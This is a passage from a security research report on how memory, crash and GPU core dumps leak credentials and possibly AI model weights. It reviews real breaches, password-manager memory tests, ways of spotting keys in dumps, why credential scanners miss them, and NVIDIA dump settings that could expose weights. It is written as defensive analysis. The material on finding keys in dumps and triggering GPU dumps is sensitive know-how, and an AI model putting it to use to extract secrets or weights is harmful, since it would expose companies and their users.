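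Whoever collected the dumps requested them many times. Distributed Denial of Secrets, a collective that publishes leaked data, later released 410 GB of them to journalists and researchers. Lee (2025), in *We are currently clean on OPSEC*, counted 2,729 dumps of 130 to 291 MB each, all from 4 May 2025. If evenly spaced over the whole day, that would be one every 32 seconds. Each dump contained only the fragments in memory at the time, but thousands of them together come closer to a recording of the server's traffic than any single crash dump could.

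The fragments included usernames and passwords in plain text. The hacker used them to log in to TeleMessage's administration panel, and a screenshot from the panel appears to list 747 US Customs and Border Protection officials. The dumps also contained messages, including a discussion among a cryptocurrency firm's staff about which senators would support a bill. The hacker did not obtain the messages of Waltz or other cabinet members.

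Some messages in the dumps were still encrypted. *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs* (Lee, 2025) reproduces one WhatsApp record whose text is encrypted under a session key, which is itself encrypted under a public key. A thief would need the matching private key to read it. Lee found private keys in the same dumps but had not worked out what they were for, so it isn't known whether they would have decrypted these messages. This kind of encryption gives little protection if the same program keeps the private key in its memory.

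TeleMessage did not discover the leak itself. The hacker expected the company to cover it up, so they went to journalists, and TeleMessage took the server down shortly after the story appeared. According to the timeline in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (Lee, 2025), a second hacker had also downloaded many files by the next day. The first hacker pointed out that anyone else could have found the address just as quickly, and asked how long it had been open.

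This case has better official confirmation than Cariad's. NIST's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that attackers exploited the exposed address in May 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 July. By 16 July, GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, had seen 11 IP addresses attempting the same attack. TeleMessage had suspended its service more than two months earlier, so some of the attackers may have been looking for other companies with the same flaw.

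### Files and text taken from support systems

Okta, which provides login services to other companies, had a breach in autumn 2023 that involved browser recordings. When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff routinely ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a record of the traffic between a browser and a website. A HAR file carries a similar risk to a memory dump, because the sender wants to show a fault and may not notice what else is in the file. Bradbury (2023), in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, warns that HAR files can include session tokens. A session token shows a website that its holder has already logged in, so a thief who copies a live one can take over the session without a password.

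The files were in Okta's support system, which is separate from the production service. The thief used a service account that could view and update support cases. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traces the breach to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop. The service account's password had ended up in the employee's Google account. Okta thinks the thief most likely took it from the Google account or from the employee's personal device, but has not established this.

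Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the thief had access to files from 134 customers. The thief used tokens in some of those files to hijack the Okta sessions of five customers. An administrator's Okta session can be particularly valuable because Okta controls logins to a company's other systems. Okta later disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) that the thief had also downloaded a report of customers' names and email addresses.

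Customers noticed the breach before Okta did. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and BeyondTrust, which sells access-security software, did the same on 2 October. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five lessons learned from Okta's support site breach*, 1Password accepted Okta's assurance that Okta had not been breached and began investigating the employee who had uploaded the file. BeyondTrust kept insisting that Okta was the source.

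Okta overlooked its logs of the thief's downloads for 14 days because its investigators searched only for activity linked to support cases. Opening a file through a case recorded one type of event, but the thief used a separate "Files" tab, which recorded a different type of event with a different record number. On 13 October, BeyondTrust supplied an internet address that the thief had used, and three days later Okta found the compromised account by searching for that address. Okta received the final hours of logs late, so it did not discover several more stolen files until 19 October.

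The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 exposed text that people had typed into support cases. Drift is a website chatbot made by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and often support cases. Thieves broke into Salesloft and stole the access tokens Drift used for these connections, which let them read the Salesforce data of hundreds of organisations.

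Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, described its own losses in detail. The thieves first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August, spent several days learning how it was organised, and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had pasted in keys or logs while describing a problem. When it searched the stolen text with custom scanners, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to log in to its services.

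Cloudflare replaced all 104 secrets and found no suspicious use of them, so unlike the session tokens at Okta, these are not known to have given anyone access. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that Google found the thieves had searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Cloudflare also saw them try to check a token with TruffleHog, a free tool that companies use to find their own leaked secrets.

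Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had disconnected Drift from its customers' Salesforce systems. In its initial alert, Salesloft asked customers to renew the connection but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers therefore had no particular reason to start replacing the secrets in their support cases.

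The thieves did not take attachments from Cloudflare. Customers normally send crash dumps and support bundles as attachments, so the thieves would have obtained a key pasted into the conversation but not one inside an attached dump. Okta is the closer comparison for crash dumps because the thief there went straight to the uploaded files.

### Error reports intercepted in transit

In 2013, Der Spiegel described a method used by Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). An agent entered into a database an identifier for a target's computer, such as its internet address. The system then alerted the agent whenever that computer crashed and Windows prompted the user to send an error report. An internal presentation suggested that XKeyscore, the NSA's tool for searching intercepted internet traffic, picked out the reports. Lee's *Two really simple things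 Microsoft can do to make Windows more secure* quotes a passage saying that the presentation called this a "neat way" to get "passive access" to a machine, which meant reading what the machine sent out without yet tampering with it.

Cluley's *NSA spying on Microsoft Windows crash error reports* explained at the time that this was possible because Windows sent crash reports unencrypted by default. The published accounts describe information about the computer's setup and software faults. A security researcher told eWeek that, over time, an organisation's reports could show which applications on its network were vulnerable. That would help an attacker choose a way in, but it is different from finding a password in the report.

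Most Windows error reports, at least as of 2009, did not include a memory dump, so how much memory the NSA could have read depends on which reports it intercepted. If the dumps that users did send were also unencrypted, an interceptor could have searched them for credentials, but there is no public example of this. Neither the targets nor Microsoft is known to have detected the interception, which became public only because of leaked documents.

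### How far the cases support the Storm-0558 hypothesis

None of these incidents matches Microsoft's hypothesis that an intruder stole from an internal debugging environment, but they do support some of its steps, as the table shows.

| Step in the hypothesis | Cariad and TeleMessage | Okta | Salesloft Drift, at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A production process had a secret in memory that a dump could capture | Yes | Not tested; the file was a browser recording | Not tested; customers typed the text |
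| The secret survived redaction | Not tested; the accounts mention no redaction | Live tokens remained in uploaded files | Tokens remained in the text |
| Someone moved the file to a less protected system | No; outsiders downloaded it directly | Yes; customers uploaded it | Yes; customers pasted the text |
| The thief used a trusted account or connection | Not needed for the dump | Yes | Yes |
| The thief found and used the secret | The finders did | Yes, against five customers | No known use |

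These incidents most strongly support the idea that an ordinary production service can have working credentials in its memory and that a stranger can extract them from a dump quickly. Microsoft's signing system was supposed to be better protected. Redaction would have had to miss its key, and Cariad and TeleMessage may not have had that safeguard. A signing key can also be harder to find than a password. A tool that searches for readable text will miss a key stored as raw bytes, although a thief who knows the program's memory layout could still locate it.

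Okta's breach supports a different part of the hypothesis. The files had left the systems where their secrets were protected, the thief entered through a legitimate account, and the company did not see the theft in its logs. However, customers had sent the files deliberately for routine support, while the transfer of Microsoft's dump remains unproven. Okta could also correct its mistake because its logs were only weeks old, an advantage Microsoft did not have.

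The cases make it more plausible that a leak like the one Microsoft described could happen. But they are only weak evidence for that explanation over a leak through some other kind of file, because the attackers in the Cloudflare case got tokens from ordinary text.

### Which thefts become public

The clearest examples of stolen dumps come from addresses open to the internet, because anyone can look for these addresses, and an outsider who finds a dump can give it to a journalist without the company's consent. GreyNoise counted about 2,000 IP addresses scanning for Actuator pages in the 90 days before mid-July 2025.

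If an intruder copies a dump from an internal server, only the company can notice, and only if it logs who reads the files. Even when the stolen secret is later used, the victim may not know where it came from. The Okta breach was discovered largely because several of the targets were security companies that monitored their own systems closely and, in BeyondTrust's case, refused to accept that the fault was theirs. A less capable victim might have reset a few passwords and stopped investigating.

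Suppose thieves took ten dumps from open addresses and ten from internal debugging environments. If half of the thefts from open addresses became public but only one in twenty of the internal thefts did, the public record would contain five thefts from open addresses and an average of 0.5 internal thefts. These rates are invented, but they show why the lack of a confirmed internal theft is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

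Even a dump at an open address can go unreported. Flüpke and Kreil argue that Germany's law against hacking tools, which carries a penalty of up to two years in prison, threatens people who check whether companies protect their data. Criminals who find a dump also have good reason to keep quiet. Dumps with nothing valuable in them rarely make the news, which biases the record in the other direction. The incidents show that some dumps contain powerful credentials, but they can't be used to estimate what share do.

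### AI developers

No AI developer is known to have lost model weights or keys through a dump in any of these incidents. The closest connection is that the TeleMessage dumps contained a WhatsApp message from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to the investor Brad Gerstner. Those dumps came from TeleMessage's archive server, so they are not evidence of how OpenAI handles its own dumps. Drift is an AI chatbot, but Salesloft uses it as a sales tool and does not develop frontier models. The data stolen from Cloudflare was support text.

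These cases became known through reporting on cars, messaging apps and support desks, not through a systematic search of AI companies' disclosures in 2025 and 2026, so they do not show that AI developers or their cloud hosts have avoided the problem. A theft from a developer's internal debugging environment would also be among the hardest to detect from outside.

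## Experiments and surveys of what dumps and crash reports contain

Researchers have used two methods to study how often dumps contain secrets, which the known incidents can't show. Some make dumps of running programs and search them for passwords or keys they know are in use. Others count the secrets in crash reports a company has already collected, or count the servers that let anyone download heap dumps.

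### Password managers and browsers

A password manager keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted store that opens with one master password, so its developers have more reason than most to keep passwords out of memory. In *Keep your memory dump shut*, Chatzoglou, Kampourakis and colleagues (2024) tested 12 desktop password managers and 12 Chrome plugins, but not the password managers built into browsers.

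The researchers installed each product on a clean Windows 10 virtual machine in January 2024 and used it in six situations. After each situation, they dumped the memory of the product's processes, or the browser's processes if the product was a plugin, and searched the dumps for plaintext passwords. The programs had not crashed, but a full process dump after a crash would normally capture the same memory. A basic minidump might miss the passwords.

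| When the researchers made the dump | Desktop products with the master password in the dump | Desktop products with a saved password in the dump | Plugins with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| After entering the master password | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| After locking the product by hand | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| After the product locked itself | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| After adding a new password | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| After clicking on a saved password | 6 | 7 | 2 |
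| After restarting without entering the master password | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 12 desktop products and ten of the 12 plugins left a password in plain text in at least one situation. Some situations did not apply to some plugins, for example because the plugin had no automatic lock. Four desktop products still had a password in memory after the user locked them by hand, when they should no longer have needed it.

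Many dumps contained several copies of the same password. A dump of NordPass held 24 copies of a newly added password, and a dump of 1Password taken just after the user typed the master password held ten copies of it. Extra copies make a password easier to find and harder for the program to erase completely. A leaked master password is more serious than a leaked saved password, because it opens everything in the store.

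The desktop versions of Kaspersky, KeePass 2 and Sticky Password left no plain-text passwords in their dumps. The dumps may still have contained passwords, because a program can keep a password in memory in a disguised form that a plain-text search misses. Chatzoglou and colleagues mention a recent flaw in KeePass that let attackers recover the key protecting its password store.

Only two of the seven vendors the researchers contacted accepted the finding as a vulnerability. Most of the others replied that an attacker would already need to have taken over the computer with elevated privileges. The researchers answered that software running without special privileges could dump the memory of every desktop product except 1Password. Some vendors also doubted that disguising the passwords would help, since an attacker who worked out the disguise could reverse it.

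The vendors' main argument is reasonable for malware, which could also record the user's typing, but much weaker for crash dumps. The computer's own error-reporting system may send a dump elsewhere without any attacker on the machine, and someone could then steal it with access only to the place where it ends up.

A similar dispute arose in May 2026 over Microsoft's Edge browser, after a security researcher reported that it loaded every saved password into memory in plain text at startup. VandenBrink (2026), in *Cleartext Passwords in MS Edge?*, repeated the test for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring service. He opened the browser without visiting any website, made a memory dump and confirmed the finding. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Edge will load all your passwords into memory in plaintext*, Chrome uses the same underlying code but decrypts passwords only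 when the user asks to see them or fill them in.

Microsoft replied that the behaviour fell within its expected threat model because the risk began only after an attacker had compromised the device, but it still changed the browser. Windows Central's *Microsoft reverses course on Edge password handling* reports that Edge version 148 stops loading the passwords at startup, and heise online's *Microsoft Edge* reported about two weeks after the disclosure that updated versions no longer loaded them at startup. The comparison with Chrome suggests that an ordinary design choice can determine whether a dump contains one password or all of them.

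These tests covered desktop programs, not the servers that hold signing keys, but they show that even developers of security products often leave secrets in memory longer than necessary. Chatzoglou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 30 Android applications, in which 29 disclosed information from memory that helped researchers recover users' passwords.

### How long a secret stays in memory

The modern experiments continue work from 2004, when Chow and colleagues traced passwords through a simulated computer. They listed crash dumps and crash reporting among the ways such data could leak. They said the problem arose because most programmers, unlike designers of cryptographic software, did not know they had to clear secrets. A password would therefore receive no special treatment once it entered an ordinary text buffer.

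One of their tests used Emacs, a text editor in which a user can also run commands. Emacs keeps a history of recent keystrokes, which included any password the user typed into a command. Neither feature was faulty on its own, so a review of either one could easily have missed the leak. A dump of the editor would have contained the password even if the command had erased its own copy.

In one simple fix, the researchers added a little code to the Mozilla browser to clear text strings when the program discarded them. This greatly reduced leftover form data without noticeably slowing the browser. In their 2005 experiments, Chow and colleagues applied the same idea throughout a Linux system, clearing memory whenever a program released it. Data typically survived at most 1.35 times as long as the program needed it, compared with 10 to 100 times as long when the system waited for new data to overwrite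 it. Most workloads ran about 1% slower.

Clearing memory on release does not protect data that the program still holds. In some of the 2005 workloads, programs released less than 10% of the memory they had allocated. The same limit applies to a server that keeps a signing key from startup to shutdown, because it cannot safely clear the key before a crash.

Chow and colleagues found that restarting their test machines without switching off the power left most of the memory intact. Some laptops retained test data even after 30 seconds without power. A dump taken after a restart could therefore contain data from before it, although this depends heavily on the hardware, and the laptops in the experiment are long out of date.

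Secrets are harder to erase from memory in Java, which is relevant to the heap dumps at Cariad and TeleMessage. A Java program cannot overwrite an ordinary text string after creating it. According to *Cryptoscope* (2025), a password stored in a string stays in memory until it is removed by the garbage collector, which reclaims unused objects. A programmer can instead store the password in an array of characters and overwrite that, but a web framework may already have copied the password from the user's request into a string.

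At the other extreme, some secrets are in memory so briefly that a dump will usually miss them. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports an experiment with a cryptographic library for graphics processors in which secret keys stayed in the processor's memory for less than a millisecond, while copying all of that memory took more than ten seconds. The researchers still recovered keys with a more targeted method, so the keys' short lifetime did not protect them from an attacker already on the machine.

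A crash is different from a slow copy because it can stop the program at one instant. The dump then contains a short-lived key if the crash happens while the key is in memory. Suppose that a service handles λ key exchanges per second at random times and that each key stays in memory for τ seconds. If crashes are unrelated to the exchanges, the probability that a crash catches at least one key is

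1 − e^(−λτ).

With ten exchanges per second and a lifetime of one millisecond, λτ is 0.01 and the probability is about 1%. With 1,000 exchanges per second, it is about 63%. The formula assumes that no trace of a key remains after use, but the older experiments show that one often does. It also leaves out crashes caused by the cryptographic code itself, which would be more likely while a key is present.

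A key that signs every login is much more valuable than a key used for one exchange, and much more likely to be in a full dump.

### How a key can be recognised in a large file

A thief with an 8 GB dump still has to find a key of perhaps 32 bytes, and so does a company that wants to check the dump before sending it to an engineer. The search is easiest when the value is known, so a company that has its own signing key can look for exactly those bytes, whereas a thief usually has to recognise a key without knowing its value.

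Some keys have a recognisable format. *Argus* (2025), a study of secrets in source code, gives as examples Amazon Web Services access keys, which may start with "AKIA", and private keys stored as text with a standard opening line. These markers make such keys easy to find even in a huge file. Keys can also have a recognisable binary structure, with fields that give their type and length.

When a key has no marker, its randomness can give it away. A good encryption key is a random sequence, while program code and text contain many repeated values. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

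H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of bytes in a block that have the value i. If all 32 bytes in a block are different, each has a proportion of 1/32 and H is 5 bits, the highest possible score for a block of that size. A block in which every byte is zero scores 0. English text of the same length usually scores around 4 or less, so the difference from a random key is not large. A search also has to cope with compressed images, encrypted messages and other data that looks random but contains no key.

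The mathematical structure of some keys can provide a more certain test. In RSA, a common system for digital signatures, the private key is based on two large prime numbers, and their product is part of the public key. Anyone with the public key can therefore test whether a number found in a dump is one of those primes. The encryption system AES uses a fixed rule to expand its key into a longer series of values, so a block of memory that follows the rule is very probably an expanded AES key. These tests produce almost no false alarms, but each works for only one kind of key, and only if the dump contains the relevant numbers in the expected form.

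The location of a key is another clue, because programs usually store a key in a structure with other fields, such as its length and a pointer to related data. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, tested how much this helps in finding the session keys of OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login. They trained machine-learning classifiers on heap dumps in which the keys' positions were known, then ran them on more than 15,000 other dumps.

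The simplest classifier received only raw blocks of memory. Based on the published counts, it found about 86% of the blocks containing keys, and about 94% of the blocks it flagged did contain one. The best classifier also used the sizes of memory structures and the pointers between them. It found about 98% of the keys, and about 99% of its detections were correct. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier that never reported a key would still classify more than 99% of the blocks correctly.

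This experiment shows that finding a key in a dump can be practical even when the key has no readable marker. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew that the dumps came from OpenSSH, had its source code and could train on thousands of examples. They acknowledge that the classifier might fail on a new version of OpenSSH with a different memory layout. They also tested the method on whole-machine memory, but to identify pointers and structures in the operating system's kernel, so the results do not show how well it finds keys in a whole-machine dump.

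An intruder in a debugging environment could have some of the same advantages, because the symbol files engineers keep there can describe how a program arranges its data. The intruder would still have to choose the right dump and know which program had used the key.

### Why credential scanners can miss it

Companies use credential scanning mostly to catch programmers who leave passwords or keys in source code. According to *Argus*, rule-based scanners mainly look for formatted patterns such as fixed prefixes and standard opening lines. *Argus* defines a secret as something that appears in plain text in a code repository. A scanner built for code repositories will work on the parts of a dump that resemble source code or configuration files, but several features of memory can defeat it.

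A program often converts a key from its text format into raw bytes or a large number before using it. The converted key lacks the opening line of the text format, and its bytes may be in a different order from those in the original file. If new data has overwritten the text version, the dump can contain a usable key that a text rule can't match.

Text can also change form in memory. Many Windows programs use two bytes for each character, so a scanner that expects one byte per character may not recognise a prefix. In their 2004 tests, Chow and colleagues found that a password on its way from the keyboard to the screen existed as keyboard codes, ordinary text and a different set of codes used by the display system. Some programs held it as separate one-character strings. The researchers warned that a simple search for the password would therefore miss many of its copies.

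A secret may also be split between buffers. A network program, for example, can receive the beginning of a token in one block of memory and the rest in another. The dump may store those blocks far apart, so a scanner that reads the file from start to finish won't find the complete token. An engineer using a debugger could follow the program's pointers and reassemble it.

Stored and uploaded dumps are often compressed, which leaves almost none of the original text readable and hides all of these patterns from a scanner that doesn't unpack the file. The scanner may also stop at a size limit meant for source files, which are rarely more than a few megabytes, while a dump can be thousands of times larger.

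A scanner could look for random-looking bytes as well as text patterns, but false alarms would be a problem. An 8 GB dump contains about 268 million separate 32-byte blocks. If a test wrongly flagged one block in 10,000, it would raise about 27,000 false alarms. An engineer who needed the dump to fix an outage could not check them all by hand. A company would have to combine several tests, or use its knowledge of the program to search only the places where keys belong.

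These weaknesses are inferred from how scanners and dumps work, not measured by comparing scanners on production dumps. They make it plausible that a scanner missed a key in the Storm-0558 case, but Microsoft has not described the limitations it found in its own tool. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a dump contains no keys, unless the company has tested the scanner on dumps known to contain keys.

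### Secrets in 2.5 million browser crash reports

The largest survey of crash reports, *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat and Saxena, 2018), covers 2,493,278 reports, collected over six years, that users had sent to a browser's maker. The paper does not name the browser. The maker had published the reports in a partly anonymised form, then removed them after someone reported that they contained sensitive information.

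They found 621 passwords, 21,298 session and token identifiers, and about 9,000 email addresses. If each password came from a different report, about one report in 4,000 contained one. On the same assumption, about one in 117 contained a session or token identifier.

All of these secrets came from two database fields, which held the address of the page the user was visiting at the time of the crash and the user's description of the problem. The researchers searched only those fields and did not examine the memory portion of the reports. They state that a minidump may contain passwords and encryption keys, but they did not measure how often it does.

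The web addresses contained secrets because some websites put login details in the address. If the browser crashed as a user was logging in, the address in the report could include the username and password. Users put passwords in the comments because they wanted help. One user, reporting that the software had failed to save the password for a site, gave the username and password and explained where on the page to log in. Memory redaction would not have removed either kind of secret.

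To protect users, the researchers searched with keywords such as "password=" and did not check the records by hand. Their counts are estimates because some matches may not have been real passwords, and the searches would have missed passwords written in unexpected ways or in other languages. They also could not tell how many session identifiers still worked. Websites may cancel sessions within minutes, unlike passwords, which users may keep for years.

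The survey is still useful evidence about redaction. The browser's maker had deleted the email and login fields and shortened many IP addresses, but apparently left the URLs and comments untouched. It removed data from where it expected secrets and missed the same kinds of data elsewhere. A dump can have the same problem if a company removes the structure that normally holds a key but not a temporary copy of the key in another buffer.

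The survey also shows that secrets reach crash-report collectors without any attack, and in this case the collector made them public. But most were individual users' credentials for other companies' websites, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often a server's crash dump contains the key to a whole service.

### Counts of exposed heap dumps

Surveys of Spring Boot Actuator, the diagnostic component involved in the Cariad and TeleMessage leaks, measure how many heap dumps a stranger could download. These dumps are copies of actual memory, but the surveys don't examine what they contain.

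After the TeleMessage breach, GreyNoise's h0wdy tried to find out how many other services had the same flaw. As of 14 July 2025, h0wdy had found 334 internet addresses running Actuator, using two search engines for connected devices. Of these, 217 had an information page open to the public. h0wdy thought this suggested that heap-dump pages might be open too, but did not establish how many heap dumps were available.

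The 217 figure is weak evidence because a service's information page can be open while its heap-dump page is closed. Wiz's December 2024 analysis, *Under the Radar*, explains that later versions of the framework make only the health and information pages public by default. Many of the 217 services could have been using those defaults.

Wiz took a more direct count in its customers' cloud systems and found that 2.3% of internet-exposed Actuator instances provided heap dumps without a login. About 60% of cloud environments had at least one Actuator instance, and 11% of those had one exposed to the internet. Of the environments with an exposed instance, 24% had a misconfiguration that Wiz's scanner detected.

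In 1,000 cloud environments like those of Wiz's customers, about 600 would therefore use Actuator, 66 would expose it to the internet, and 16 would have a misconfigured instance. The 2.3% figure doesn't apply to the 66 environments, because it is a share of instances and one environment may have many. Wiz sells the scanner that finds these problems, and its customers may not be typical. They might be more careful than other companies, since they pay for security software, or have larger and more complicated systems.

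Estimates of the total number of Actuator services also differ widely. Wiz cites about 92,000 from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, while h0wdy found 334 addresses seven months later, partly through Shodan. The number is unlikely to have fallen that much. The searches probably used different criteria, so neither figure is a sound basis for estimating the number of open heap dumps worldwide.

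According to Wiz, developers often remove the protection in a test environment to diagnose a fault, and the change then reaches production unnoticed. When it published the analysis, Wiz knew of no widely documented attacks on exposed heap dumps, but it suggested that earlier breaches might have gone undetected or been attributed to something else. The Cariad findings appeared in the same month as the analysis, and the TeleMessage breach followed in May 2025.

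A login page does not protect heap dumps if the password is easy to guess. *Java Spring Boot "heapdump" scans* (Ullrich, July 2026) describes attackers requesting heap dumps with a common default username and password. They also tried an address other than the framework's usual one. A survey that counts only heap dumps available without a login would miss services that these attackers could still reach.

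### What it would take to measure the rate

None of these studies gives the probability that a production dump contains a high-value key. The experiments use programs known to be handling passwords or keys, so they can show that a secret persists under those conditions, but not how often those conditions occur when a program crashes. The browser survey counts secrets that reached a collector but does not cover memory, and the Actuator surveys count access to memory but do not examine its contents.

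A company could measure how often its production dumps contain keys by searching a random sample of them for the keys its services were using at the time. The sample would need to include dumps from both ordinary services and login systems, since one kind would not represent the other. The company would also need to test the search on dumps containing known keys to find out how many it misses.

The sample would have to be large if such leaks are rare. If a company searches n independent dumps with a perfect scanner and finds no key, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Finding no key in 300 dumps would rule out a rate above about 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 dumps. If the scanner found only half of the keys, the company would need twice as many dumps.

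Even a low rate could matter to a large company. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one dump in 10,000 contains a high-value key. A company that collected 100,000 dumps a year would collect about ten with such a key. An engineer who opened 200 dumps a year would open one about every 50 years, and might not recognise the key. A company therefore can't dismiss the risk just because its engineers have never seen a key in a dump.

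## Whether a GPU core dump could carry model weights

The incidents and experiments so far mostly involved small secrets, such as a password or a key, in the memory of an ordinary processor. Model weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and while a model is running, they are mainly in the memory of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the calculation for large AI models. NVIDIA, a leading GPU maker, lets programmers save that memory to a file, called a GPU core dump, when a program fails. The feature is off by default, but if someone turns it on without changing its other settings, the dump includes the part of memory that holds the weights. This makes a leak possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way.

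### From the fault to the file

A GPU runs the same function on thousands of threads at once. Kaichao You's *CUDA Core Dump*, an August 2025 guide from the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running large language models, explains what happens when one thread tries to read an address outside the memory its program is using. The GPU raises an exception and passes it to the driver, the software that controls the GPU. Normally, the driver just marks the program's GPU context as unusable. A context is roughly the GPU's equivalent of a process and has its own memory addresses. The host process, which runs on the server's ordinary processor, continues and detects the fault only when it next needs something from the GPU. By then, the error message often names the wrong function, so a developer may have little information about the cause without a dump.

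If GPU core dumps are enabled, the driver saves the GPU's state when a fault occurs. In a sample log from NVIDIA's debugger manual, *CUDA-GDB*, the driver collects the state of each group of processing units, works out the file's layout and then writes out global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds a model's weights. The sample contains only 1 GiB of global memory. After writing the dump, the driver aborts the host process, which can cause the operating system to write a second dump containing the host's memory.

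Many failures leave no GPU core dump. A common one is running out of GPU memory, which the driver reports as an ordinary error. According to You, hardware errors do not trigger dumps either, because the driver cannot trace them to a particular thread.

A dump can also fail partway through. NVIDIA warns that the program may appear frozen while the driver writes the file, and that ending the program then may abort the dump. Many production systems automatically restart a service that stops responding, which could cut off a large dump. The incomplete file might still contain some of the weights.

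The driver normally writes the dump to the program's working directory. The debugger manual gives the default file name as "core_" followed by the time, host name and process number, ending in ".nvcudmp". NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for programs that change these settings themselves, gives a different default, starting with "core.cuda". A clean-up job that looks for only one of these names could leave files with the other on the disk.

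Operators often run models in containers, and the system may delete a container and its files after a failure. You's advice is therefore to send the dump to persistent storage. This is sensible for debugging, but the file then remains after the program ends, possibly in a shared directory that people without access to the running model can read.

The driver can also pass the dump straight to another program. NVIDIA's example sends it to a compression tool, but an operator could instead use a command that uploads it to another machine. Engineers can inspect the file on an ordinary workstation without a GPU, so a GPU core dump can follow the same path to a debugging environment as any other crash dump.

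### What the settings include

The table shows the defaults that matter most for weights.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU core dump after a fault | Off | The driver writes no file |
| GPU core dump on request | Off | Nobody can trigger one through the driver's request pipe |
| Contents of a GPU core dump | All memory regions that the dump procedure can access | The file includes global memory, and therefore the weights |
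| Host core dump after a GPU core dump | On | The operating system may also save the host process's memory |

An operator can change the settings through environment variables, which a program receives when it starts, or by having the program call NVIDIA's functions. If the two conflict, environment variables set before NVIDIA's software initialises permanently override the function calls. NVIDIA chose this to avoid changing the behaviour of existing systems. So even if a developer writes a program to omit global memory from its dumps, an engineer can later include it by starting the program with different environment variables, without changing the code.

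To leave the weights out of a GPU core dump, an operator uses the "skip_global_memory" flag, which NVIDIA describes in two ways. According to its debugger manual, the flag stops the driver from dumping global memory. According to its programming reference, the flag leaves out global data "that does not belong to any context". A running model's weights belong to a context, so the flag would not remove them if the second description is read literally. vLLM's guide recommends the flag as a way to skip GPU memory, in line with the first description.

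The available evidence favours vLLM's reading. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, a follow-up guide by Kaichao You, shows the log of a dump made with this and other skip flags. The driver reported writing 0 bytes of global memory, even though the test program had a small array on the GPU. The documentation does not settle the question, so an operator who relies on the flag could check the log for the same zero.

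In the NVIDIA forum thread *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a user set all the recommended skip flags on an H100 GPU, but the log still showed the driver writing 60,664,320,160 bytes (about 60.7 GB) of global memory, roughly three-quarters of the memory on the usual 80 GB version. The user did not know why, and the thread does not establish what the memory contained. The driver was version 535, which may have been too old to recognise the flags. NVIDIA's release notes pair version 530 with CUDA 12.1, and describe the flags as replacements for older settings in CUDA 12.5. This is one unverified report, but it suggests that setting the flags isn't proof that the driver applied them.

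Software updates could cause a similar problem. Setting the variable CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP kept GPU memory out of core dumps, but NVIDIA removed support for it in release 13.0. Suppose a company updates its software but still sets the variable in an old start-up script. If the new version ignores the variable, as programs usually do with variables they don't recognise, the company's dumps would include GPU memory again.

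A program can also undo its own protection, because each call that sets the flags replaces any set earlier, according to NVIDIA. If one part of a program sets the flag to skip global memory and another later sets only the flag for compression, the second call puts global memory back into the dump, even though each part of the code looks correct on its own.

NVIDIA now recommends a flag that suppresses the host dump by stopping the driver from aborting the host process. The vLLM guide advises against the flag because of a serious bug, reported by You, in which the host could miss the GPU fault and continue with corrupted data. An operator who follows the guide gets a GPU core dump without weights, but may also get a host dump, which can contain secrets.

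These defaults apply to NVIDIA's driver. AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon Web Services' AI chips use different drivers, so an operator would have to check each driver's defaults.

### Dumps on request

Some GPU programs hang instead of crashing, for example when two groups of threads each wait for the other to finish. A hung program raises no exception, so it doesn't trigger an automatic dump. If the operator enabled on-request dumps before starting the program, the driver opens a named pipe (a special file through which programs can exchange data) for each process that uses the GPU. Anyone who can write to the pipe can make the driver save the GPU's state. The follow-up guide does this by writing a megabyte of zeros, because a shorter message might get stuck in a buffer.

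Since release 12.7 of NVIDIA's debugger, engineers have also been able to use it to save a dump of a running program without ending the program.

In the Volkswagen and TeleMessage leaks, outsiders could request heap dumps whenever they wanted. The GPU pipe is normally reachable only from the server, so a thief would first need an account or a foothold on that machine and permission to write to the pipe. Someone with that much access might find an easier way to copy the weights, but the pipe could still help an intruder with limited permissions, because the driver reads the memory and writes the file for them. The intruder could also trigger a dump from every GPU within a few seconds instead of waiting for each to fail.

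### How large a full dump would be

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so an operator would have to spread the model over several of them. A server commonly has eight H200s, with 1,128 GB in total. If the operator divides the weights evenly among the eight, each GPU holds 125 GB of weights and has 16 GB left, mostly for the requests it is processing.

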